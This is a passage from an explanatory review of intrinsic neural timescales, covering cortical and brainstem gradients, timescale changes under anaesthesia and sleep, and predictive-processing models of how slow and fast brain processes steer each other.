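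Anatomy offers some support for this. Many excitatory synapses are on spines, small projections from a neuron's branches. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have more densely packed spines in higher areas, and modellers have used spine density to set the strength of excitation in each area. The best-known model of the gradient (Chaudhuri and others, 2015) also includes long-range connections between areas. *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness* describes how a brief pulse of input to V1 travels up the hierarchy and takes longer to decay in each successive area. When V1 receives random noise instead, the autocorrelation of the resulting activity is shortest in V1 and longest in prefrontal areas.

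Long-range connections make the gradient harder to explain because they could spread slow activity everywhere. Suppose a fast area with a time constant of 50 ms receives feedback from a slow area whose activity decays over 500 ms. If the feedback has a strength of 0.1, the fast area's response drops quickly at first, then leaves a slow tail about 11% as large as the slow area's activity. An electrode in the fast area would record two timescales, one of which comes from the slow area. If the strength were 1, the tail would be slightly larger than the slow area's own activity, and most of the difference between the areas would disappear. The gradient can survive only if long-range feedback is fairly weak or the slow signals partly cancel out.

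Zeraati and colleagues describe a working-memory task in which response timescales differ abruptly between MT and MST, two neighbouring visual areas that process motion. Large-scale models suggest that nonlinear interactions across the cortex can produce such a difference without a matching one in the areas' intrinsic properties.

Synapse types probably matter too. The NMDA receptors that could sustain ignition are slow. Genes for these receptors, and for receptors of GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, are more active in higher areas. In models, activity usually lasts longer when synapses are slower. Strong inhibition among inhibitory neurons can also produce the slow activity a network needs for working memory.

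Shi and colleagues tested the role of cell biology more broadly by trying to predict each neuron's timescale from the genes active in the 0.2 mm cube of tissue around it. Gene activity accounted for 14% of the variation in timescales, compared with 2.5% for brain region alone. Cell properties therefore vary within regions in ways related to timescales. The other 86% remained unexplained, perhaps partly because the gene data were averages for each cube rather than measurements from the recorded neurons.

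### Slow neurons outside the cortex

Shi and colleagues found that median timescales in mice were about five times longer in the midbrain and hindbrain than in the forebrain, which includes the cortex. The median was only tens of milliseconds in parts of the cortex, hippocampus and striatum, but several seconds in many areas of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. One might expect these evolutionarily older structures below the cortex to be fast if timescales lengthened with distance from the senses throughout the brain. The thalamus was among the fastest structures, and its timescales did not follow the hierarchy.

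Most of these neurons had more than one timescale, so the team used a weighted average for each. A neuron whose autocorrelation combines 90% of a 50 ms decay with 10% of a 2,000 ms decay gets an average of 245 ms. A small slow component can therefore make a neuron look slow. But this doesn't seem to explain the fivefold difference, because the team got similar results when they fitted a single exponential to each neuron.

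The brainstem works slowly because it helps regulate breathing, circulation and feelings of fullness, which all require keeping track of the body over seconds, minutes or longer. It also holds the eyes still between movements by converting brief velocity commands into a lasting position signal. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* reports that activity in the neurons responsible decays over times ranging from 0.5 to 50 seconds in larval zebrafish, with a similarly broad spread in primates.

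Some of the slow activity in the mice may reflect their behaviour. They were in the dark without any task, but they could still move, and slow changes in movement or alertness would lengthen the autocorrelation of any neuron whose activity tracks them. The finding also comes from only one species. A replication that included the animals' movements in the analysis would make it more convincing.

The brain-wide recordings also complicate the idea that each region has its own timescale. Shi and colleagues found that regions differ mainly in their faster neurons. Above a certain cut-off, the timescales had nearly the same distribution everywhere, close to a power law with an exponent of 2. Doubling the timescale therefore roughly halves the number of neurons that are at least that slow, so about half as many neurons have timescales above 4 seconds as above 2 seconds, in both the cortex and the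 brainstem.

A network close to instability would produce this pattern. Its activity mixes components that decay at different rates, some of them almost zero. If the rates are evenly spread near zero, there are twice as many below 0.5 per second as below 0.25. A timescale is 1 divided by a rate, so there are also twice as many timescales above 2 seconds as above 4. Shi and colleagues showed that a chaotic network with a few very strong connections can produce the same power law without careful tuning. The distribution may not be a power law, because a log-normal curve fitted about as well.

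### Attention and memory

An area's timescale can change within a single session. In the V4 study, monkeys watched several striped patches and had to detect a small change in one of them. When they attended to the patch that the recorded neurons responded to, the slow timescale averaged 141 ms, compared with 115 ms when they attended elsewhere. It lengthened significantly in 24 of 32 sessions, while the fast timescale stayed at about 5.5 ms. The analysis accounted for changes in firing rate, which attention also affects.

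Slightly stronger feedback could account for this. In the single-unit example with τ = 20 ms, increasing the feedback from 82.6% to 85.8% lengthens the timescale from 115 to 141 ms. The paper compared several network models that were more realistic and reached a similar conclusion. The best model had connections arranged by distance across the cortex, and attention made these connections slightly more effective. Giving individual neurons different biophysical properties was not enough to reproduce the recordings.

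Raposo and colleagues looked for something similar in people's behaviour. Fourteen participants waited for a target at one of two or four locations, and the team measured how reaction times rose and fell with the length of the wait. These fluctuations had a timescale of 0.09 seconds with two locations and 0.16 seconds with four, a difference they attribute to greater demand. The two-location figure is hard to interpret because the analysis gave about 0.08 seconds even on shuffled data. The four-location figure is more reliable, since shuffling reduced it to 0.05 seconds.

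In a separate group of 23 people, those with shorter EEG timescales before the target appeared responded faster. Timescales also fell once the target appeared. A long timescale may therefore help people while they are waiting or monitoring several places, but hinder them when they need to react to something new.

Timescales also tend to lengthen during working memory, and surface recordings in people have shown this across many association areas. Cirillo, Fascianelli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Intrinsic Timescales in the Macaque Dorsal Premotor Cortex*, measured the timescales of monkey neurons before the memory period of a task. Neurons with longer timescales later carried more information about the location of the monkey's response. *Correlated variability in primate superior colliculus depends on functional class* found a similar difference between neurons in the superior colliculus,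 a part of the midbrain that helps to control eye movements. Neurons active while a monkey waited to move its eyes had the longest timescales, and neurons active during the movement had the shortest.

In the mouse recordings, neurons whose responses depended on the animal's choice or reward had longer timescales than those whose responses didn't, while sensitivity to the visual stimulus made no difference. But when Shi and colleagues compared neurons within each of 12 major structures, only the effect of reward remained significant, and only in three of them. The overall effect of choice may partly reflect where in the brain these neurons are, although the smaller samples within each structure would also have made an effect harder to detect.

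### Are slow areas the conscious ones?

The cortical gradient is good evidence that the brain integrates information in stages. Early areas respond to the current sound, and areas progressively further from the senses respond to words, sentences and whole stories. We would expect some version of this gradient if, as workspace theory holds, fast processors supply a slower system that keeps their results available. But the gradient doesn't show that experience occurs in the slow areas.

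When the words of the story were in random order, the areas with the longest windows stopped responding reliably. The listeners could presumably still hear the words, but they couldn't follow the plot. The slow areas may contribute to the experience of following a story, but reliable tracking by those areas doesn't seem necessary for hearing speech. The experiment can't exclude the possibility that these areas were still active and might have supported the experience of each word in a way that differed from person to person, but it gives no reason to prefer this explanation.

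The brainstem is also a problem for equating slow processing with conscious processing. Brainstem neurons that hold the eyes in position retain information for many seconds, far longer than most neurons in the cortex, yet people don't experience this. Parts of the brainstem help keep a person awake, and so may be necessary for consciousness, but that is different from determining what the person is conscious of.

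The gradient doesn't help to choose between the main theories. The areas that needed whole paragraphs or more include medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the precuneus and temporoparietal junction, much further back. Workspace theorists can point to the first, and supporters of integrated information theory to the other two. All of these recordings came from awake people and animals, so to find out whether slow activity matters for being conscious, researchers have to compare it with activity under anaesthesia or in deep sleep.

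## Timescales when consciousness is lost

If slow activity helps make a brain conscious, it should change when someone goes under anaesthesia or falls into deep sleep. It does, but timescales lengthen in some recordings and shorten in others, even in the same kind of patient.

The direction matters most for the temporo-spatial theory of consciousness, which Georg Northoff and Zirui Huang proposed in 2017. The theory starts from the activity the brain produces on its own. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* explains that the theory gives a separate mechanism to each of four dimensions of consciousness. The level of consciousness depends on "nestedness", in which slow fluctuations contain and shape faster ones. The content depends on "alignment", in which the brain's response to a stimulus fits into these ongoing fluctuations. How the content feels depends on "expansion",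 which makes the response stronger and longer. The fourth dimension, access, covers thought and report.

Nested activity is roughly scale-free, meaning that no single timescale stands out. For example, if power is inversely proportional to frequency, halving the frequency doubles the power, whether the starting frequency is 10 cycles a second or 0.1.

According to this theory, several timescales are therefore necessary for being conscious at all, but not sufficient. *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* describes nestedness as a readiness for stimuli to become conscious. Nestedness should break down in deep anaesthesia, in dreamless sleep and in unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, in which brain-injured patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. It should survive in vivid dreams and in locked-in syndrome, in which patients are conscious but almost completely paralysed.

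The theory doesn't clearly predict whether the average timescale should rise or fall. *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness* states only that certain changes in timescales may lead to loss of consciousness. Either direction is arguable, because traces that last too long would blur new input into old, and traces that fade too soon would leave the brain unable to connect one moment with the next. But if a change in either direction counts as support, the average timescale can't test the theory.

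### Propofol and brain injury

In *Timescales of Intrinsic BOLD Signal Dynamics and Functional Connectivity* (2018), Huang, Liu and colleagues expected timescales to lengthen, because the EEG slows when people lose consciousness. They used fMRI to scan 23 healthy volunteers given propofol, a common anaesthetic that strengthens inhibition in the brain. Fifteen completed scans while awake, lightly sedated and deeply sedated, and after recovering. The team adjusted each person's dose. At about 1 microgram per millilitre of plasma, volunteers responded sluggishly to spoken commands, and at about 1.9 they didn't respond at all.

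The team measured how strongly the signal at each point in the brain correlated with itself one image (2 seconds) later, and calculated the signal's mean frequency. A longer timescale means a higher correlation and a lower mean frequency. By both measures, timescales lengthened from waking through light to deep sedation, then returned to normal on recovery. The difference between waking and deep sedation was only just significant (p = 0.042 and 0.038), but it was also present in nine volunteers after a stricter correction for head movement.

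Two other groups showed the opposite result, with shorter timescales. Twelve surgical patients had slightly longer timescales under light sedation, as the volunteers did, but at a surgical dose of 4 micrograms per millilitre their timescales were clearly shorter than when they were awake (p < 0.001). Timescales were also shorter in 21 patients with disorders of consciousness after brain injury than in 28 healthy people, though not as short as in deep anaesthesia.

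Huang and colleagues suggest that propofol acts in two stages. It first makes neighbouring neurons synchronise, which lengthens local timescales and interferes with communication between distant areas. At higher doses, local synchrony collapses as well. They support this order by noting that local timescales drifted significantly during light sedation while long-distance connectivity did not. They rightly call the conclusion tentative, because a significant change in one measure and a non-significant change in another don't show that the two measures changed differently.

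The brain-injured patients' connectivity was as low as in deep anaesthesia, but their timescales lay between those of anaesthesia and waking. Huang and colleagues think this suggests that, if some of these patients were partly conscious, timescales follow the state of consciousness more closely than connectivity does. Some may have been, since about 15 to 25% of patients who seem unresponsive show brain activity in response to commands, according to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (Ping, Guan and colleagues, 2025). But Huang and colleagues would need evidence that the conscious patients were the ones with longer timescales.

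### Anaesthesia in five species

In the preprint *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* (2025), Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues calculated 6,958 features of each brain signal and looked for any that anaesthesia changed consistently, whereas Huang and colleagues chose their measures in advance. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues used fMRI data from 15 people and from macaques, marmosets and mice, and calcium imaging of single neurons in nematode worms. The drugs included sevoflurane, propofol, isoflurane and ketamine.

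Of these features, 541 changed in the same direction in all 14 comparisons. If the directions had been random, only about one feature would have done so. Many of the features are variants of one another, so these aren't 541 independent findings. Their common theme is that a signal's past predicted its future less accurately under anaesthesia. Autocorrelation fell, forecasting errors rose, and the average intrinsic timescale shortened in all five species. An effect of the drugs on blood flow is an unlikely explanation, because the changes also appeared in worms, which were recorded with calcium imaging, a method that doesn't depend on blood flow.

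Luppi and colleagues reproduced these changes in a model of the human brain by weakening all the connections between regions. When they lowered their overall strength by about 6%, all 13 features they examined changed in the same direction as under anaesthesia. This fits the earlier point that feedback lengthens timescales, although many biological effects could weaken connections.

### Sleep

Sleep provides a comparison without drugs. It consists of rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when vivid dreams are common, and non-REM sleep, which has three stages, from N1 (the lightest) to N3 (the deepest). Klar, Çatal and colleagues (2023), in *Auditory inputs modulate intrinsic neuronal timescales during sleep*, used fMRI to scan 17 people while they were awake, in N2, and asleep with just over five minutes of sound from a film playing. Timescales were longer in N2 than in waking in all seven networks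 examined. When the sound played during sleep, timescales across the cortex as a whole shortened to the waking level or below.

None of the participants remembered the sound, but only four stayed fully asleep throughout. Some of the shortening might therefore come from people starting to wake up.

Electrical recordings mostly show longer timescales. Zilio (2021), in *Are intrinsic neural timescales related to sensory processing?*, found longer EEG timescales in anaesthesia, in unresponsive wakefulness syndrome and in sleep from N1 to N3. They weren't longer in locked-in syndrome or in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement. Being unable to move therefore doesn't alone explain the longer timescales.

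*Sleep Modulates Neural Timescales and Spatiotemporal Integration in the Human Cortex* (Cusinato, Seiler and colleagues, 2025) reports two timescales estimated from electrodes inside the skulls of 106 people with epilepsy. One was estimated from the broadband signal, which covers a wide range of frequencies, and the other from the changing strength of gamma activity. Both were longer in sleep. The broadband timescale lengthened by about 105 ms in N3 (deep non-REM sleep, also called slow-wave sleep) and the gamma timescale by about 31 ms, with much smaller changes in REM sleep, according to *Neuroscientists discover brain rhythms slow down during sleep in two distinct ways* (Dolan, 2025). *Intrinsic timescales of spiking activity in humans during wakefulness and sleep* (Hagemann, Kehl and colleagues, 2022) also reports that spiking timescales in the medial temporal lobe were longest in slow-wave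 sleep.

Results sometimes differ even among electrical recordings. *Multiscale intracranial EEG dynamics across sleep–wake states* reports stronger long-range temporal correlations in the non-REM stages N2 and N3 than in waking or REM sleep, but in some earlier recordings of neuronal activity, these correlations broke down in non-REM sleep.

| State | Method | Timescales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
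| Propofol sedation | fMRI | Longer than in waking | Huang and colleagues |
| Surgical propofol anaesthesia | fMRI | Shorter than in waking | Huang and colleagues |
| Disorders of consciousness | fMRI | Shorter than in healthy people | Huang and colleagues |
| Anaesthesia in five species | fMRI, calcium imaging | Shorter than in waking | Luppi and colleagues |
| N2 sleep | fMRI | Longer than in waking, but shorter again with sound | Klar and colleagues |
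| Anaesthesia, unresponsive wakefulness, N1 to N3 | EEG | Longer than in healthy waking people | Zilio |
| Locked-in syndrome | EEG | No lengthening | Zilio |
| N3 sleep | Electrodes inside the skull | Longer than in waking | Cusinato and colleagues |
| Slow-wave sleep | Spikes | Longest of the stages compared | Hagemann and colleagues |

### Why the results disagree

Differences between drugs can't fully explain the conflict, because it also appears in brain-injured patients, whose timescales were longer on EEG and shorter on fMRI. The two methods measured fluctuations of different speeds. The EEG studies that Klar and colleagues cite covered 1 to 80 cycles per second, so the slowest fluctuation lasted one second. Huang and colleagues kept fluctuations between 0.02 and 0.1 cycles per second, so the fastest lasted 10 seconds.

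A brain could slow down in one range and speed up in the other. Suppose its activity has a fast component with a time constant of 50 ms and a slow one with a time constant of 10 seconds, and anaesthesia changes these to 200 ms and 5 seconds. In an EEG recording that filters out the slow component, the correlation at a lag of 100 ms rises from 0.14 to 0.61. In a scanner that takes an image every 2 seconds, almost nothing of the fast component remains from one image to the next, and the correlation between successive images falls from 0.82 to 0.67. One researcher would correctly report longer timescales and the other shorter ones. (This ignores the blurring effect of the blood response.)

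Luppi and colleagues propose that something like this happens in anaesthesia, so that the brain's timescales converge on a narrower range. Their idea would suit temporo-spatial theory, since a narrower range would leave less room for nesting. But it rests on comparing separate experiments. It also needs an explanation for why EEG and fMRI give different results under anaesthesia, given that Watanabe and colleagues found the two methods' timescales closely correlated in people at rest. Luppi and colleagues analysed only the fMRI, but the volunteers who received sevoflurane also had EEG recorded during their scans, so part of the data for a direct test already exists.

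Slow waves are another reason for long EEG timescales. In deep sleep and under propofol, large groups of neurons fall silent and become active again together roughly once a second, producing waves so large that they dominate the EEG. Dolan reports that around the troughs of slow waves, broadband timescales rose by 171% and gamma timescales by 51%. A slow wave keeps the signal similar to itself for hundreds of milliseconds, but it need not carry information about what the person heard or saw. A longer EEG timescale in sleep is therefore poor evidence that the sleeping brain integrates information for longer.

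How deeply consciousness is reduced may explain why fMRI timescales lengthened in sedation and N2 sleep but shortened in surgical anaesthesia and after severe brain injury. This pattern fits Huang and colleagues' two stages. The surgical patients are the best evidence for this explanation, because timescales lengthened at the low dose and shortened at the high dose in the same twelve people. If depth is the reason, fMRI timescales should also shorten as people pass from N2 into N3 sleep.

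Filtering makes the size of the fMRI changes hard to interpret. White noise is uncorrelated over time, but after the filter Huang and colleagues used, its correlation at a lag of 2 seconds would be about 0.70. The filter can't by itself create a difference between waking and sedation, but it limits how large a difference the measure can show. The fluctuations that remain after filtering last 10 to 50 seconds each. *From rest to task* gives the usual range for the timescales of consciousness as 10 to 50 ms at the lower end and 3 to 5 seconds at the upper end. A change in these slower fluctuations could therefore affect the background conditions for experience, but it doesn't measure how much time an experience spans.

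### The average, the gradient or the response

The average timescale can lengthen or shorten, so it can't be a simple measure of consciousness. An average may also hide several processes. In *Multiple Intrinsic Timescales Govern Distinct Brain States in Human Sleep*, Lendner, Lin and colleagues (2024) found several timescales in intracranial recordings, some of them specific to a brain region or a stage of sleep.

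The gradient from fast sensory areas to slow association areas might matter more. Luppi and colleagues found that anaesthesia shortened timescales most in the areas where they had been longest, which would flatten the gradient. Uniformly weaker feedback would have this effect. For example, if two areas have units with time constants of 50 ms, but one has 90% feedback and the other 50%, their activity decays over 500 and 100 ms. If anaesthesia weakens all feedback by a tenth, the decay times fall to 263 and 91 ms, so the slower area goes from five times as slow as the other to about three times.

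Chance could account for some of the flattening. If noise makes an area's waking timescale look too long, the area will usually show a larger drop on the next measurement. Even if the two sets of values were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between an area's waking value and its change would be about −0.7. Averaging over many recordings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Evidence from sleep suggests that the gradient weakens but does not disappear. *Gradients in signal complexity of sleep-wake intracerebral EEG* describes differences in sample entropy across the cortex. Sample entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is, and it is usually lower in areas with longer timescales. These differences shrank in N3, the deepest stage of non-REM sleep. In REM sleep, most areas returned to near their waking values, but the primary visual and auditory areas did not. This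 roughly fits the idea that dreaming depends on association areas while the sleeper remains cut off from the senses.

Yet Cusinato and colleagues found that in deep sleep, broadband timescales still increased from sensory to association areas, while gamma timescales decreased. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation* reports the usual gradient in a single anaesthetised marmoset. A brain can therefore have slow association areas and fast sensory ones without being conscious. Consciousness might still require the gradient to have a minimum steepness, but none of these studies identifies one.

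The response to input is harder to judge. The shortening that Klar and colleagues observed suggests that a sleeping brain can still adjust its timescales in response to sounds. They think this adjustment might be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface* concludes that primary sensory areas may also still respond to stimuli under propofol, while signals fail to spread and to interact with feedback from higher areas. If so, how far a signal travels may be a better sign of consciousness than how long it lasts in one place.

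### Unresponsive but dreaming

All these comparisons depend on deciding who is unconscious, usually by whether they respond. Ping and colleagues distinguish complete loss of consciousness from "disconnected consciousness", in which a person has experiences but is largely cut off from the outside world. REM sleep is the familiar example. N2 sleep isn't a clear case of unconsciousness either, because people can dream outside REM sleep.

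Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, is the hardest case because it can leave people unresponsive in the middle of a vivid dream. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* describes an experiment in which six people received each of three anaesthetics. Nobody reported a dream after propofol or xenon, but all six did after ketamine. The researchers also applied a magnetic pulse to the cortex and measured the response with EEG. Under propofol, the response stayed near the site of the pulse. Under xenon, it spread widely but as a stereotyped slow wave. Under ketamine, it was nearly as complex as when people are awake.

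The ordinary EEG shows the same pattern. According to *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, power falls much more steeply from low to high frequencies under propofol and xenon than during waking, but the slope stays close to its waking value under ketamine. A steeper slope usually means a longer timescale, so slow EEG activity seems to follow the loss of experience more closely than the loss of responsiveness. Zilio's results in locked-in patients also support this.

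The fMRI results look different. In Luppi and colleagues' comparisons, autocorrelation also fell in macaques that ketamine had made completely unresponsive. If the monkeys were dreaming, shorter fMRI timescales are a sign of disconnection from the world and not of unconsciousness. But monkeys can't report whether they dreamed, and the dose may have been high enough to stop experience altogether. In *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia*, rats' brains still responded in a complex way to stimulation at a dose that made the animals unresponsive, but the response became less complex when the dose was doubled.

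Luppi and colleagues' most direct evidence about causes comes from two other macaques with electrodes in the thalamus. Stimulating the centromedian thalamus woke the animals while they were still receiving propofol and reversed the changes in their brain signals. Equally strong stimulation of the ventrolateral thalamus didn't wake them. The changes therefore don't simply reflect the drug's presence. But centromedian stimulation restored arousal, connectivity and responsiveness along with timescales, so the experiment can't show which of these brought consciousness back.

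Alpha waves illustrate how a reliable marker of lost consciousness may not be its cause. Alpha power shifts from the back of the head to the front under propofol and in non-REM sleep, but not in REM sleep or under ketamine. Yet Ping and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing alpha activity, or strengthening the sleep rhythms that overlap with it, left unresponsiveness unchanged. They consider the evidence too limited to settle whether alpha activity has a causal role. A comparable experiment on timescales would have to lengthen or shorten them without also waking the brain in other ways.

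## How slow and fast processes steer each other

A brain or a network can contain fast and slow processes that have no effect on each other. For example, two leaky integrators with time constants of 50 and 500 ms can follow the same voice, and removing one would not affect the other. Theories that connect consciousness with several timescales usually require the fast and slow processes to influence each other. In workspace theory, for example, the slow store takes its content from fast processors and sends it back to them.

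Many models of how slow and fast processes steer each other come from predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. In these models, a slow process typically sends predictions or settings to a fast one, and the fast one sends errors back.

### A slow state that controls a fast one

Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston (2008), in *A Hierarchy of Time-Scales and the Brain*, simulated one bird listening to another. They generated the song with two copies of the Lorenz system, a well-known set of three equations that can behave chaotically:

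T dx/dt = 10(y − x)

T dy/dt = x(ν − z) − y

T dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x, y and z are the system's states, T sets its speed, and ν (nu) is a control parameter. In the fast copy, T is 0.25 seconds, y determines the song's loudness and z its pitch. The slow copy has a T of 2 seconds and makes no sound. Its output is the fast copy's ν.

With these constants, the fast states decay to zero if ν is below 1, settle on steady values if ν is between 1 and about 25, and fluctuate chaotically if ν is higher. As the slow output rises and falls, it turns the chirping on and off and alters the chirping's character. This requires nonlinear equations, because a linear system can strengthen or weaken the frequencies it receives but can't create new ones, so a slow input can't make it chirp.

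The listening bird has the same equations and must infer the states of both copies from the sound. Its fast level predicts the sound and adjusts its states to reduce the error. It also estimates which ν would best explain the sound. The slow level receives the difference between this estimate and the ν it predicted as a second error, and adjusts its own states to reduce it.

How far a level adjusts depends on how reliable the error is. Suppose the slow level predicts a ν of 30 and the estimate from the sound is 20. If both are equally uncertain, the best compromise is 25. If noise makes the variance of that estimate nine times as large, the slow level should move only a tenth of the way, to 29. Predictive-processing theorists call the inverse of the variance "precision".

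Kiebel and colleagues compared this listener with one that had no slow level:

| Test | Both levels | Fast level only |
|---|---|---|
| Normal song | Smaller prediction error | Larger prediction error |
| Song stops early, after 1.4 seconds | Takes about 100 ms to register the silence | Takes about 10 ms |
| About ten times as much noise | Misses one syllable | Can't predict the song at all |

The slow level helps the listener when the sound is unreliable but hinders it when the song really changes. Kiebel and colleagues point out that the large error after an interruption is also useful, because it can alert the listener to a cat that interrupted the song.

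*A Duet for one* describes a later version of the simulation in which the listener briefly "heard" one of the missing chirps, at the right time but too low in pitch. Incorrect precisions cause a more serious failure. According to *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis*, lowering the precision of the higher level weakens the model's response to violations of the song's structure. If the model then compensates by also lowering the precision of its sensory input, it starts to produce something like hallucinations.

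The simulated listener starts with exactly the right equations, which no real bird would have, so these results show only that the scheme can work. The evidence that slow processes control fast ones is better for singing. HVC, an area of the songbird's brain, sends signals to another area called RA. *A Hierarchical Neuronal Model for Generation and Online Recognition of Birdsongs* describes an experiment in which cooling HVC slowed the song at every timescale without changing its acoustic structure, and cooling RA didn't affect the timing. The paper's model behaves the same way, because HVC's control signals to RA last longer when HVC runs slowly. But almost any model in which HVC sets the pace would do this, whether or not it used prediction errors.

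### One word for several letters

In the birdsong model, both levels change continuously. A deep temporal model instead moves in steps, and each step at the higher level covers a whole sequence of steps at the lower level. *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a clock whose second hand makes a full turn for each tick of the minute hand.

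Suppose someone has read "She parked the" and expects the next word to be CAR, CAT or CUP. The word is a single higher-level state that stays the same while the letters change. It predicts the letters and their order, and each letter in turn provides evidence about the word:

| What the reader has seen | CAR | CAT | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence so far | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 10% | 10% |
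| CA | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| CA and a smudge that is four times as likely from a T as from an R | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The reader still thinks the word is probably CAR, although the smudge looks more like a T. If the letter were clearer, so that a T would produce that shape a hundred times as often as an R would, the probability of CAR would fall to 7%. When the reader finishes the word, the result goes up to the sentence level, which changes once and then sets the expectations for the next word. The model fails if the context is strong enough to override good evidence, or so weak that every smudge changes how the word is read.

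Friston and colleagues built a simulated reader along these lines. Its "letters" were pictures of a bird, a cat and seeds, and its words were arrangements of these pictures in four quadrants. Its model included six possible four-word sentences, and it had to classify each as happy or sad. It moved its gaze to the place that should reduce its uncertainty most. In one run, it saw a cat in the first quadrant and immediately inferred the word "flee", the only word with a cat in it. It then assigned a high probability to a bird in the next quadrant without having looked there.

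In Friston and colleagues' model of reading, the sentence level changed only after the lower level had finished a word, and the lower level then waited for the sentence level to update. The sentence level therefore stayed active while the eyes moved, which they compare to recordings from prefrontal cortex. This resemblance is weak evidence for the model, because they chose the schedule for computational simplicity and say that both levels could instead update together.

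They also reproduced two familiar brain responses. When the final word appeared in an unexpected form (the equivalent of capitals), the simulated activity differed most from normal at about 170 ms, like the mismatch negativity, an EEG response to an unexpected sound or image. When they made the whole sentence eight times less likely in advance, the difference lasted longer and resembled the P3. The model's ability to produce both responses is a real advantage, but the exact times mean less because they depend on the assumption that each update takes 16 ms.

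Repeated items cause another problem, as Friston and colleagues acknowledge. If each letter predicts only the next one, a model reading BANANA can't predict whether an A will be followed by an N or by the end of the word. To do so, it would also have to track its position in the word.

### A slow state that mixes rules

A model that stores whole words or sentences needs to know them beforehand. Jiang and Rao (2024), in *Dynamic predictive coding*, had a network learn rules of change instead. The lower level describes the current frame of a video with a list of numbers, r. It also has five matrices, V₁ to V₅, each of which turns the description of one frame into a prediction for the next. The higher level supplies five weights, w₁ to w₅, and the network predicts

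next r = ReLU[(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₅V₅) r]

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The higher level can therefore blend the rules as well as select one. Jiang and Rao present this as a generalisation of the birdsong model, in which the slow level controls only a single number.

Suppose there are just two rules, one that shifts the image a pixel to the right and one that shifts it a pixel to the left. With weights of 1 and 0, the network predicts motion to the right. If the object hits a wall and turns back, the prediction fails, and the network adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error until they reach 0 and 1. Between bounces the weights can stay the same, even though the object moves in every frame.

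Jiang and Rao trained the network on video clips, each about a third of a second long, from a walk along a forest trail. The higher level's activity had a time constant of 5.5 frames, compared with 2.2 for the lower level. They hadn't given the higher level a longer time constant, but they had assumed that a single rule applies throughout a clip, which makes a slow higher level likely from the start.

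The two levels also came to hold different information. In a second set of videos, handwritten digits moved up, down, left or right. A classifier using the higher level identified the direction of motion 74% of the time but the digit only 21% of the time. A classifier using the lower level identified the digit 76% of the time and the direction 47% of the time.

The model offers an explanation of postdiction, the effect of later events on earlier percepts. When a digit suddenly reversed direction, the network at first placed it further along its old path. As the error corrected the higher level, the network's estimate of the digit's position shifted to the new path. People show a similar pattern. In experiments by Hogendoorn and others, an unexpected reversal in apparent motion interfered with responses along the old path at about 350 ms and along the new one at about 620 ms. Jiang and Rao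 predict that between those times, the interference will be strongest at the point of reversal.

That prediction may depend on how they measured position, which was by the centre of mass of the predicted image. An equal blend of "left" and "right" could produce two faint digits, with the centre of mass in the empty space between them. If people's percepts behaved like this, interference might appear on both the left and the right but not in the middle.

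With only two levels, the network couldn't predict any of the bounces. Jiang and Rao added a third level that learned whether digits bounced straight back or turned clockwise. After one bounce, the network could then predict a digit's direction after the next, but not when that next bounce would happen. The middle level moved to a new state only when the error at the lowest level exceeded a threshold, which the researchers estimated after training.

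### Updating at event boundaries

People watching a film may use a similar threshold. According to event segmentation theory, the brain keeps a model of the current situation and uses it to predict what happens next. When the predictions become less accurate, perhaps because a character leaves or the location changes, the brain updates the model and the viewer perceives the start of a new event.

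In *Discovering event structure in continuous narrative perception and memory*, Baldassano, Chen and colleagues (2017) looked for these updates in brain activity while people followed a story, without having anyone mark the events. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method which assumes that a brain region moves through a series of hidden states, each with its own pattern of activity across the region. The method estimates when one state gives way to the next. The fewer states it takes to fit a recording best, the longer the region's events last on average. If 60 states fit a ten-minute recording best, the events last ten seconds on average.

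Events lasted seconds in sensory regions and up to minutes in high-level areas such as the angular gyrus and posterior medial cortex, in line with the cortical gradient. Other researchers found the same trend in children. In *Developmental changes in story-evoked responses in the neocortex and hippocampus*, the method identified events in about 70 of 100 regions, and event lengths in five- to eight-year-olds correlated closely with those in the oldest group (r = 0.78).

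The longer events are comparable in length to the ones people notice. *Temporal dedifferentiation of neural states with age during naturalistic viewing* describes 16 observers who watched an eight-minute Hitchcock film and pressed a key whenever they felt one event had ended and another had begun. At least five observers agreed on each of 19 boundaries, which were between 6.5 and 93.7 seconds apart.

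A hidden Markov model always divides a recording into states, even if the activity drifts smoothly, so a good fit isn't enough to show that the brain holds a pattern and then switches. As with discrete percepts, a better test compares pairs of moments that are the same time apart. If the brain does hold and switch, activity should be more similar when both moments fall within one event than when they fall on either side of a boundary.

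Brain activity at a boundary also seems to affect memory. Baldassano and colleagues found that activity in the hippocampus, which helps form new memories, rose at boundaries in high-level areas. The size of the rise predicted how well the event's pattern returned when people later recalled the story. According to *The Hippocampal Film Editor*, the hippocampus responds most strongly to the boundaries that most observers mark. In the longer of the two films studied, this held after the analysis accounted for many changes in sights and sounds.

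It is less clear that a failed prediction triggers the update. *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation* points out that people also perceive boundaries when a change is predictable. Baldassano and colleagues found that when listeners already knew a story, high-level brain areas began to show the pattern of an event before it started. Memory must have prompted that change, because an event that had not yet begun could not have contradicted the old model. Prediction errors may therefore be one of several triggers.

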